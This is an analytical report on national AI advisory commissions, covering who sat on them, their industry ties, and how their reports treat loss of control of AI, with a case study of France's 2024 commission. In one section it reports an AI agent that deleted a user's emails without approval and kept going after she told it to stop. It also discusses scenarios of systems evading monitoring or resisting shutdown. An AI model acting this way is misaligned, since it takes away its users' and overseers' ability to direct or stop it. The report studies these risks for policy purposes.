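# National AI advisory commissions: who sat on them and what they said about losing control of AI

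## What the commissions are and how their reports can be compared

An AI advisory commission is a body that a government or legislature appoints to report on AI policy but that has no power to set it. Members usually come from companies, universities, public administration and civil society, and most keep their ordinary jobs while they serve. Since 2016, France, Canada, the United Kingdom, the United States, Germany, China and the European Union have each set up at least one.

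The commissions' reports differ widely in how they treat the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI systems. Some never mention it, while others make recommendations about it. Critics often attribute the difference to the roster, meaning the list of members and the posts they held while serving. They argue that executives will not warn a government about their own products. Checking that claim against the documents requires settling a few questions first, starting with which documents count.

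### Who appoints a commission and who writes its report

A head of government or a minister normally picks the members and sets the mandate, which states the commission's task, questions and deadline. The mandate can determine much of what a report covers. When Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne announced France's commission in September 2023, its purpose was to "help make France a country at the forefront of the AI revolution", according to CASD's *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*, a notice from a French research-data centre. That purpose calls for an industrial plan, whoever the members are. Canada's newest council has a broader task. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists adoption, "national champions" and computing infrastructure, as well as safer AI and the protection of democracy. The government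 calls the council's advice independent, though Carney will "play an active role" in setting its agenda, as Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role' in new AI advisory*.

A commission's member list does not show who wrote its report. In a large commission, a secretariat, often made up of civil servants on loan, commonly drafts the report from the members' discussions, and the members then amend and approve it. Canada's council will have a small team inside the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister. In other bodies the members do the writing, and those on Canada's 2025 task force wrote separate reports under their own names. If officials drafted a report that omits a risk, the omission may be theirs as much as the members'.

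Three other kinds of document resemble a commission's report. The first is the report of a parliamentary inquiry, in which elected politicians take evidence and sign the findings. At the request of both houses of France's parliament, one deputy and two senators wrote a report on AI, which the parliamentary office for science and technology examined in November 2024 (Office parlementaire d'évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques, *Compte rendu n° 198*, 2024). Eight months earlier, the same office had questioned the two chairs of the government's commission about their conclusions (*Compte rendu n° 188*, 2024). Germany combined the two forms in its parliament's study commission on AI, which had equal numbers of legislators and outside experts.

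A government strategy sets out decisions and commits money. A review on Vie publique, the French state's public-information site, puts state investment in the 2023–2025 phase of the national AI strategy at €1.1 billion, a sum no advisory commission can commit. Canada's announcement makes the same distinction, leaving ministers and departments accountable for policy while the council advises on a strategy the government has already adopted.

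The third related type of document is the scientific assessment, which summarises research without giving advice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) belongs to a series requested at the first AI safety summit. More than 30 people wrote it and had full discretion over its content, while nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations gave only technical feedback. The report makes no specific policy recommendations that could be compared with a commission's.

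Some bodies resemble commissions but fall outside the definition or on its edge. The US workforce commission described on the Urban Institute's *Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce homepage* falls outside because two think tanks host it without a government appointment. The "Super Intelligence Force" that President Trump announced in October 2026 is best treated as a borderline case. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president, the defense secretary and the Treasury secretary among its members, and they can act on their own advice. The force must report within 120 days, and Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that it had adopted its charter by mid-October.

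The table lists the main bodies by the year of their best-known report. It starts in 2017 and omits the White House's 2016 report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, because federal officials produced it with no outside members.

| Year | Country | Body | Size | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | United Kingdom | Independent review for the government | 2 | *Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK* |
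| 2018 | France | Villani mission | 1, with a small team | *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* |
| 2019 | European Union | High-Level Expert Group on AI | 52 | *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* |
| 2019 | China | New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee | under 12 | *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* |
| 2020 | Germany | Bundestag Study Commission on AI | 38 | Final report |
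| 2021 | United States | National Security Commission on AI | 15 | *Final Report* |
| 2023 | United States | National AI Advisory Committee | 27 when appointed | *Year 1 Report* |
| 2024 | France | Artificial Intelligence Commission | 15 | *AI: Our Ambition for France* |
| 2025 | United Kingdom | Single adviser to the government | 1 | *AI Opportunities Action Plan* |
| 2025 | Canada | AI Strategy Task Force | just under 30 | Separate reports by members |
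| 2026 | Canada | National Council on AI | 13 | None yet |

### What counts as loss of control

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. Both happened on a small scale in February 2026, when Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, connected an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest deletions but wait for her approval, and it began deleting emails anyway. It continued after she told it to stop, and she could not halt it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it. The likely cause, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), is that the software lost her original instruction while compressing a very large inbox to fit the model's working memory.

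Yue regained control in the time it took her to sprint to the machine. The policy debate is about cases where nobody can reach the machine in time, or where reaching it does not help. People have not settled how hard an event must be to stop before it counts as loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions and found no common one. They sorted scenarios by how much harm they do and how hard that harm is to interrupt. They call an event that is easy to contain a "deviation", which fits Yue's inbox incident. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is reserved for permanent outcomes such as human extinction.

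Official texts differ on whether a loss of control has to be permanent. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025), describes it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report adds that there must be "no clear path to regaining control". This report uses a definition closer to the EU's, which does not require the loss to be permanent, because a stricter one would exclude commissions that worried about a serious but recoverable failure. A passing complaint that chatbots make mistakes still does not qualify, because people can correct those mistakes.

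Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot, because it had learned to reach a location rather than to collect the coin.

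The coin-seeking agent was misaligned but easy to switch off, so misalignment does not always mean loss of control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, write that a system that robustly pursues what its developers intend stays controllable, while one that does not may still be held in check by other safety measures. Control can also fail without misalignment. Stix and colleagues allow for simple malfunctions, and Yue's agent, which apparently lost an instruction, looks more like one of those. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people could lose control through sufficient disruption by AI, without any AI gaining it. A commission can therefore write at length about alignment without addressing whether anyone could stop the system.

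These reports also discuss several other harms, which need to be distinguished from loss of control. In misuse, the system does what its user wants, but the user wants something harmful, such as to commit fraud or make a pathogen. Bias is a pattern of unfair outputs, which the operator can in principle find and correct. AI can cause job loss while working exactly as its owner directs. Bengio and colleagues classify malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as job loss separately, and count loss of control as a malfunction. Catastrophic risk is a broader term for the possibility of very large harm from AI, whether through misuse, accident or loss of control. A report can therefore address catastrophic risk, for example in a chapter on AI-designed pathogens, without discussing loss of control.

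A passage about someone deliberately instructing a system to escape oversight counts as describing loss of control, because the outcome is a system that nobody can stop. The harder case is "passive" loss of control, in which institutions hand over so many decisions that people can no longer follow or reverse them, even though no system resists. A passage on this counts if it describes people who could not take the decisions back, but not if it only warns about over-reliance or fading skills.

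"Control" can also mean a country's control over the technology it depends on. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024) warns in its opening pages that France must rise to the challenge "or risk losing control of our future". The passage is about the United States and China, and expresses fear of depending on technology that other countries own. Canada's announcement likewise promises "sovereign control over critical AI capabilities". A country could own every chip and model it uses and still be unable to stop one of those models. Searching these reports for "control" will therefore return many sentences that are not about losing control of AI.

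### Two measures for comparing the texts

The comparison uses two measures created for this report. The treatment scale scores how a text deals with loss of control, from 0 to 3. The competitiveness share is the fraction of a report's recommendations that mainly concern investment, computing power, talent, adoption or national champions (domestic companies that a government backs to compete abroad).

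Suppose a hypothetical commission makes 25 recommendations. Sixteen concern competitiveness: five on funds and tax credits, three on computing centres, four on training and recruiting engineers, three on wider use of AI in small firms and hospitals, and one on backing a domestic model developer. Its competitiveness share is therefore 16 out of 25, or 64%. The other nine cover retraining for displaced workers, union consultation, privacy, two kinds of bias audit, disinformation, energy use, school lessons about AI and a national testing institute.

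Two of those nine are debatable. The invented report justifies its testing institute partly as a way to attract companies, and its school lessons partly as a source of future engineers. Counting both as competitiveness raises the share to 18 out of 25, or 72%. Each recommendation changes the share by four percentage points, so a gap of five or ten points between two reports of this length means little.

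The treatment score depends on the passages about loss of control and on what, if anything, follows from them. The same 25 recommendations could go with any of the four scores:

| Score | Rule | What the invented report would contain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loss of control absent | Chapters on jobs, bias and fraud, and nothing on systems that people cannot stop |
| 1 | Named and set aside | A paragraph noting that some researchers fear such systems, and calling the idea remote |
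| 2 | Analysed as a real risk | Several pages on how a system might evade monitoring and why shutdown could fail |
| 3 | Analysed and tied to a specific recommendation | The same pages, and a testing institute instructed to check models for that ability before release |

Only the institute's instructions change between the last two rows, and the competitiveness share stays at 64% throughout. The measures can vary independently, so a report mostly about industrial policy can still score 3. The link in the last row must be explicit. A testing institute set up to catch biased hiring software earns no points on this scale, even if it might later test for something else. A report also can't score above 1 just for mentioning the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that many AI researchers and executives signed in May 2023.

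The scale is coarse at 1, where a careful ten-page rebuttal gets the same score as a dismissive sentence. It records how a commission dealt with the risk, not whether the commission was right, on which reasonable people could differ. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 empirical studies and rated the case for loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious gaps in validity. They state that the label is not an estimate of probability, and their evidence covers systems available up to mid-2025, which newer models have since surpassed.

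The competitiveness share is even cruder because it ignores size. It gives the €10 billion investment fund that France's commission proposed the same weight as a leaflet. Scores also depend on which documents are counted. The US National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) issued 19 sets of recommendations or findings with recommendations, according to its *Archived Information*, and another 14 documents that it labelled "non-decisional", including a statement on existential risk. Scoring only the recommendations would miss that statement, while scoring the statement alone could give the impression that the committee did little else. When a body has many publications, each score therefore has to be listed with the document it is based on.

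### Counting the members

A member's affiliation is the sector the count places them in: AI developer, other business, academia, civil society (including unions) or government. Official lists can make the sector hard to determine. The Canadian announcement of October 2026 names 13 people but gives almost none of their posts. *Carney picks big-name researchers and investors for new AI advisory council* (Hemmadi, 2026) describes the group as researchers and investors, but one person can be both. The International AI Safety Report lists one member, Yoshua Bengio, under a university, a research institute and a non-profit laboratory. Another member, Sanja Fidler, has combined a professorship in Toronto with a senior research post at the chipmaker Nvidia.

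Even a list that gives members' posts can mislead. The UK government's July 2025 notice on the *International AI Safety Report* lists one post for most nominees to the report's international advisory panel. Germany's nominee is a "CEO", but of a research centre. South Korea's nominee has the same job title, word for word, as Nigeria's, which is almost certainly a copying error.

Past careers also make members hard to classify. Anne Bouverot co-chaired the French commission while she chaired the board of the École normale supérieure, an elite university in Paris. A list with one post per person would put her in academia, although she had earlier run the mobile operators' trade association and a biometrics company. A roster also doesn't show whether a former executive still has shares, friends and habits of thought from the old job, or left it because of a quarrel.

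"Industry" is the least helpful label because it covers both companies that build advanced models and companies that only buy them, and their interests can clash. If a model causes harm, the developer and the customer would each prefer the other to be liable. A bank that uses chatbots might also welcome strict testing of its supplier. A single figure for industry members would combine the two groups and hide the one that critics have in mind.

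The later comparisons therefore follow fixed rules:

- **AI developer** means a company that trains general-purpose models. Investors, consultancies, trade associations and firms that use AI go under other business.
- Public research institutes go under academia, whatever title their head carries. Think tanks and charities go under civil society.
- The **main count** places each member once, under the post that took most of their working time while they sat. If that is unclear, a commercial post takes precedence.
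- The **wide count** moves a member into business if, while sitting or in the five years before appointment, they held an executive job, board seat, paid advisory role or large shareholding in a company. A link to an AI developer takes precedence over a link to another firm.

The five-year limit is arbitrary, and the wide count will include some people whose old ties no longer matter to them. The two counts are best read as a range. If two of 15 members work for AI developers and three professors advise one for pay, developers hold 13% of the seats on the main count and 33% on the wide one. An argument about membership that holds at only one of those figures depends on whether the three professors are counted.

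## How membership could shape a report, and what research on other expert panels shows

Critics of France's commission and of several others argue that the choice of members explains what the reports leave out. If so, members' jobs must be linked to what the reports say. That link could be money, a shared outlook, control of the agenda or ignorance, and each would produce a different pattern across commissions.

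### How a member's job could affect the text

A member whose salary, shares or consulting fees depend on AI sales stands to lose money if a report leads to strict rules. Such a member could reduce the time spent on loss of control without arguing against the subject, for example by steering three of a commission's ten meetings towards data centres. But a chapter that only describes loss of control costs a company little, while a recommendation for compulsory tests before release could cost it a great deal, so financial interest should show mainly in what a report recommends. It might keep a report at 2 on the treatment scale, where the commission analyses the risk but proposes nothing specific.

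Commission members may share a professional outlook with industry even if they have no financial ties to it. Engineers who have spent their careers fixing faulty software may expect to fix faulty AI in the same way, and a professor who owns no stock in AI companies may have picked up that view at the same conferences. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use the term "cultural capture" for influence through shared assumptions, personal networks or ideas about who counts as an expert. One person they interviewed described industry figures who promote "the builders" as the real experts, arguing that anyone who understood the technology would not fear it.

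The chair and the secretariat usually control the agenda, because they choose the topics, the witnesses and the order of the chapters. One chair from industry could therefore matter more than five ordinary members, and the percentage of members who are executives would not reflect this.

A commission can also leave out loss of control unintentionally, because none of its members know the research. Their affiliations are a poor guide to whether they do, since a professor of computer science may never have read a paper on the subject. Governments that know little about it themselves will struggle to notice the gap. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, makes the related point that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the answer.

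The same reports could also appear for reasons unrelated to members' affiliations. A commission asked for an industrial plan will tend to produce one. A commission that reported in 2018 had far less evidence about advanced systems than one reporting in 2026. Civil servants who draft a report may repeat their ministry's existing position. There may also be a selection effect, in which a minister appoints people who already hold the view the minister wants. The membership and the report then match closely, but if those members had declined, the minister would have found others who agreed.

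| Explanation | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| Financial interest | The more members with ties to AI developers, the fewer recommendations that would cost developers money. The link is at least as strong in the wide count, which includes paid advisers |
| Shared outlook | Views follow training and career, so academics and company engineers from the same field write alike |
| Control of the agenda | The text follows the chair and secretariat, and changing the ordinary members makes little difference |
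| Missing expertise | One or two members who know the safety research lift a report above 0, however many executives sit beside them |
| Mandate | The same people write differently when the government gives them a different task |
| Date | Scores rise in every country after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, whatever the roster |
| Drafting by officials | The report resembles the ministry's earlier papers, and differs from what members write under their own names |
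| Selection effect | Roster and report both match what the minister said before appointing anyone |

Several of these effects can operate at once. They are hard to separate in AI commissions because members usually sign a common text and rarely publish votes. Researchers have had more evidence to work with in medicine.

### Votes on US drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside specialists whether it should approve a drug. Members must disclose their financial ties. They vote on yes-or-no questions, and meeting transcripts show how each member voted. Researchers can therefore compare members' votes with their financial ties.

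*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared members' financial ties with how they voted, using 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members with a financial interest only in the drug's sponsor, the company seeking approval, had odds of voting for the sponsor that were 1.49 times those of members without ties. Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so a ratio of 1.49 would raise an even chance of voting yes to about 60%. For members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, the ratio was 4.97, which would raise an even chance to about 83%. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors voted much like members without ties. Their ratio was 1.16, a difference that chance could easily produce.

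The kind of tie a member had thus mattered a good deal. *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), a Milbank Quarterly press release on the same research, reports that members who took honoraria from both the sponsor and its rivals were less likely than untied members to favour the sponsor. That finding may not carry over to AI. Approving a drug helps one company and may hurt its rivals, so ties to both can cancel out. A rule requiring every developer to test for loss of control would burden them all, so an investor with shares in several developers would have more reason to dislike it than an investor with shares in one.

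An earlier article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, covered 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004 and reported a weaker link. Members with any disclosed tie were about 10% more likely to vote for a drug than untied colleagues at the same meeting. Those with ties to a competitor were about 20% more likely to vote for the drug. Ties to the drug's own maker showed no clear effect, though only 11 meetings provided evidence on this. Self-interest explains this pattern poorly, since members with ties to a competitor would be helping that company's rival. A general sympathy for new drugs among people who work with the industry would explain it better, and that is closer to a shared outlook. The competitor result may be a fluke, however, since Pham-Kanter's larger data set showed no such bias.

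A biased vote changes a decision only if the margin is small. The same article recalculated the results of 43 meetings without the members who had ties. The tally became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at eight, and stayed the same at four, but the majority did not change sides at any of them. A 2005 meeting outside the sample, on three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors, had a different result. People who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for people without conflicts. Without the consultants, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

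Joseph Golek and James Cooper, of George Mason University's law school, argued that conflicts of interest on FDA advisory committees rarely alter outcomes. Gaffney (2015) reports in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* that they found committees with conflicted members approved 70.0% of drugs and committees without them approved 69.1%. They also used share prices to measure whether a decision surprised investors. Conflicted committees made up most of the sample but produced only 42% of the surprising approvals. However, investors who expected a biased committee to approve a drug would not be surprised when it did, which weakens the share-price test. Gaffney also points out that committees influence the FDA through their discussions as well as their votes.

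That last point matters more for AI commissions, because their members negotiate a text. One member of a drug panel can't overturn a nine-to-one vote, but a commission member who objects to a paragraph for long enough may get it removed. Studies of votes could therefore understate how much a few members can change a report.

None of this research can show that the money caused the votes. Companies may hire people who already think well of their products, and they certainly want people who know the field. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016), a conference paper on the same committees, tries to estimate each member's skill and bias separately, because members with ties to industry may also have more expertise. The FDA also keeps out people with the largest investments, so the recorded votes come from members with milder conflicts. A developer's chief executive who sits on an AI commission has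 a stronger tie to industry than almost anyone in these data.

Research on the drug committees is less useful for understanding how a commission's mandate affects its report. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, noticed that the FDA had worded the same regulatory question quite differently from one meeting to the next. They suspected that the wording swayed some votes, but did not measure this effect.

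### When the government picks the panel

The FDA's committees also allow a rough test of the selection effect. Permanent members serve for years, while the agency brings in temporary members for particular meetings. If it chose temporary members because they shared its views, their votes should match its later decisions more often than permanent members' votes do. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers 88 meetings, at which temporary members filled half the voting seats. The temporary members' majority agreed with the agency's eventual action 77 times and the permanent members' majority 71 times, a difference that could be due to chance. Even a larger difference would have been ambiguous, because the agency might have chosen temporary members who knew more about the drug.

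A much starker case is the US Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends which vaccines Americans should receive and when. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members and appointed new ones, including some vocal vaccine sceptics. The committee's job stayed the same, but over the next six months the new members voted to end the use of a preservative in flu vaccines, to stop recommending routine COVID-19 vaccination, and to leave the hepatitis B vaccine at birth to individual decision when the mother tests negative for the virus.

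That sequence is in one sense strong evidence that membership matters, but it also shows a clear selection effect. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, describes Kennedy as an anti-vaccine activist who picked the new members himself, so his views explain both who sat on the panel and how they voted.

Missing expertise was part of the same episode. In March 2026 a federal court suspended the appointments and the votes, partly because US law requires such panels to be fairly balanced. Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026) reports that, according to the court, only six of the 15 members then serving appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines, and at least six appeared to have none. The ruling was preliminary, and the government was appealing against it in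 October 2026. A minister who wants a particular answer can get it by appointing people who share the view or people who don't know enough to contest it. The roster alone may not show which happened, and the minister's earlier speeches are often better evidence.

### Influence without a seat

Companies can also shape a report that none of their employees helped to write. In early 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts, mostly in the United States, about how the industry was influencing policy on general-purpose AI. In 15 of the 17 interviews, the experts named agenda-setting, such as persuading officials to see AI as a race with China. They described direct advocacy, including private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews and influence through academics in 10. In nine interviews, they mentioned companies withholding or selectively releasing information about their systems.

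These figures count opinions about influence, so they don't measure how much any channel changed policy. The interviewers had also shown the experts a list of channels before asking which mattered, and none of the experts worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. Still, most of them did not think the industry had already captured US policy. Regulatory capture, as Wei and colleagues define it, requires a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. A commission that ignores loss of control does not meet either condition just by doing so, even if executives are pleased with the result.

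A larger successor study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), is more pessimistic. It catalogued 249 instances of what the researchers regard as capture. The most common kinds involved shaping the terms of debate and evading existing law, and the arguments that most often accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation, is red tape, or goes against the national interest. The catalogue shows that the practice exists in many places, but it does not give a rate, because nobody has counted the occasions when companies tried and failed, or did not try.

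Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested the narrower idea that companies overwhelm officials with technical material. They extracted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 US government requests about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence than others, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies supplied significantly more research and legal sources. The results give little support to the idea that public comments alone let companies capture the information officials see. Unlike public comments, which anyone can submit, seats on a commission are by invitation, and members speak to one another in private.

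A company may pay for a professor's laboratory or computing power without employing the professor, and neither the main count nor the wide count would include that tie. The counts can also miss industry funding of civil society groups. The FDA's committees include patient and consumer representatives, who seldom take money from drug companies themselves. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined the charities and support groups in which these representatives were active. At 38% of 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one representative had ties to a group that drug companies funded. At 11%, the funder was the sponsor of the drug under review. The study did not examine votes, but it suggests checking the donors of any think tank represented on an AI commission.

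### Executives who warn and professors who don't

The heads of three leading AI developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed the May 2023 statement on extinction risk. It says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, also signed. The executives' signatures count against the simplest version of the membership argument, which is that more executives mean less concern.

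Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, puts the chance of such a catastrophe at effectively zero. LeCun was then both a professor at New York University and chief AI scientist at Meta, so a commission could have listed him as an academic or as an AI developer. Either way, he would have argued for a lower risk score than Altman's signature implies. A commission that included the chief executives of three AI developers might have expressed more alarm in its report than a commission of professors.

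One response is that the executives had commercial reasons to sign. In the oldest theory of capture, established firms welcome strict rules, such as licences, because newcomers cannot afford to comply. Few of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought this was happening in AI. Only three interviews touched on companies using policy to affect competition, and most interviewees worried about rules that were too weak. Some thought a company might support regulation that merely wrote its existing practices into law. Wei and colleagues add that several companies that back regulation in public are much less supportive in private. An executive could therefore sincerely endorse a chapter on extinction and still oppose a compulsory test that the chapter would justify.

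Surveys give a broader picture than a list of famous names, although few compare respondents by employer. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and compared safety researchers, academics and industry professionals. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
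|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and industry professionals gave similar answers, but safety researchers' answers differed widely from both. If the averages hold more widely, replacing a commission's company engineers with ordinary machine-learning professors would barely change its view of the risk, while adding a safety researcher might change it more.

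Respondents who knew more about safety research tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew a fair amount about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. About 63% of respondents knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown.

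Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. The reverse is also possible, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field's experiment offers little support for the first explanation. Respondents each read one of four randomly assigned passages, including a summary of the case for concern by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and their answers barely changed. A short passage is a poor substitute for expertise, so the experiment does not show which explanation is right. It does make it less likely that a single briefing would change a sceptical commission's report.

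The survey's small size limits all these comparisons. About one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and no more than 18 industry professionals and ten safety researchers took part. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the survey, and people who join such a programme tend to be worried already. The industry professionals were engineers and researchers, whose views may differ from those of the executives who usually sit on commissions. AI has also advanced a great deal since the survey. Field cites a much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, which covered thousands of people who had written machine-learning papers. Roughly 40% of them put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. Concern was thus common among specialists, and a commission of them that never mentioned the risk would be somewhat unrepresentative of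 their profession.

### Rules on who may sit

Some researchers want to limit industry membership in advance. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes such limits for a United Nations panel then under negotiation. A central committee of 15 to 20 experts would write the main report. Its members could not work for a company or a government, or earn significant consulting fees from either, but former employees could join. Four working groups of 15 to 20 people each would write more specialised reports. Each group could include up to three experts with ties to industry, or 15% to 20% of its seats.

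Morse and colleagues propose a separate advisory council for companies. It would meet the central committee at least three times a year and comment on drafts, and it could add a footnote to the main report if all its members agreed. They want independent authors for credibility, but they also write that people in industry have "unparalleled information on AI capabilities and risks". The council is meant to provide that information without giving companies control of the text.

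Others think any such distance from industry is a mistake. A contributor to Semafor's *Debatable* argued that excluding industry "sets the table for ignorant policy", because the people building the models understand them in most detail. The objection is especially strong for loss of control, since developers employ many of the specialists who study it. A cap on industry members would treat Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, the same as a sales executive. It could therefore reduce the influence of money on a commission but make it more likely that no member knows the safety research. An advisory council only partly solves this, because companies decide what to tell it, and experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues accused companies of already withholding information from governments.

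The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, a summary of research by Birhane and colleagues, cites stricter proposals from campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries. These campaigns have called for separation between public and private interests and binding rules on how officials deal with companies.

Limits on membership work only if someone enforces them, and medicine has a poor record of enforcing such limits. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* compared the stated policies of organisations that write treatment guidelines for doctors with the disclosures printed in those guidelines. Of the 41 organisations whose policies required most members of a guideline committee to be free of conflicts, 25 had issued a guideline in which most members disclosed financial ties to biomedical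 companies.

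## France: a detailed case of a commission accused of ignoring the risk because of its members

The French government set up its Artificial Intelligence Commission in September 2023 and gave seats to people from Google, Meta and Mistral AI, a Paris start-up that trains large language models. In a later counter-report, Pause IA, a French group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, blamed the commission's membership for how little the commission had written about loss of control.

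The commission's membership does lean towards business, and its treatment of the risk of losing control of AI is thin. It is harder to show that the membership caused the thin treatment, because the ministers who chose the members had also asked them for a plan to put France at the forefront of AI, which could also explain it.

### Fifteen members and four ways to count them

Anne Bouverot chaired the commission with Philippe Aghion, an economist at the Collège de France who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize for his work on innovation and growth. The members met on Fridays at the Collège de France and gave their report to President Macron in March 2024, about six months after they started.

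The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's fifteen members met weekly with fifteen rapporteurs, most of them civil servants. The commission describes its recommendations as a "majority consensus" to which members gave their general approval, so a member could have objected to a passage without getting it changed.

The report lists the members' names but not their employers. The table adds the main posts they held at the time and shows where each member falls in the two counts.

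| Member | Main posts | Main count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippe Aghion | Professor of economics | Academia | Academia |
| Anne Bouverot | Chair of the École normale supérieure and of Cellnex, a phone-mast company | Other business | Other business |
| Gilles Babinet | Entrepreneur, co-chair of the National Digital Council | Other business | Other business |
| Joëlle Barral | Research director at Google | AI developer | AI developer |
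| Alexandra Bensamoun | Professor of law | Academia | Academia |
| Nozha Boujemaa | Executive for responsible AI in retail | Other business | Other business |
| Bernard Charlès | Head of Dassault Systèmes, an engineering software company | Other business | Other business |
| Luc Julia | Chief scientist at Renault | Other business | Other business |
| Yann LeCun | Chief AI scientist at Meta, professor in New York | AI developer | AI developer |
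| Arthur Mensch | Chief executive of Mistral AI | AI developer | AI developer |
| Cédric O | Consultant, former digital minister, adviser to Mistral AI and shareholder in it | Other business | AI developer |
| Isabelle Ryl | Director of Prairie, a Paris research institute | Academia | Academia |
| Franca Salis-Madinier | Official of the CFDT trade union | Civil society | Civil society |
| Martin Tisné | Head of a philanthropic AI programme | Civil society | Civil society |
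| Gaël Varoquaux | Research director at Inria, co-founder of the software company Probabl | Academia | Other business |

Varoquaux (2024), a member of the commission, gave his own count of its membership in *AI impact, futures stakes, and governance*, a set of slides for a conference in Shanghai: eight technology executives, four academics and three people from civil society. He did not say who belonged in which group. Seven members plainly worked in or for companies, so his eighth executive is probably either Bouverot or Babinet, who both combined business with a public role.

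Most of the disagreement about whether business had a majority comes from how Bouverot and Babinet are classified. Classifying each member by their best-known title makes Bouverot an academic and Babinet a public adviser, which gives business seven of the 15 seats. The main count favours commercial posts in unclear cases, so it places both of them in business.

| Rule | Seats held by business, including AI developers | Seats held by AI developers |
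|---|---|---|
| Best-known title only | 7 (47%) | 3 (20%) |
| Varoquaux's count | 8 (53%) | Not given |
| Main count | 9 (60%) | 3 (20%) |
| Wide count | 10 (67%) | 4 (27%) |

Business therefore had a majority under three of these four rules, which critics can cite, but not under the fourth, which defenders can cite. The share held by AI developers varies less, because only O is classified differently from one rule to another. Under every rule, about a fifth to a quarter of the members had direct ties to companies that build advanced models.

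Even the wide count leaves out some links to companies. Ryl's institute, Prairie, had Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon among its founding partners, but she did not work for any of them.

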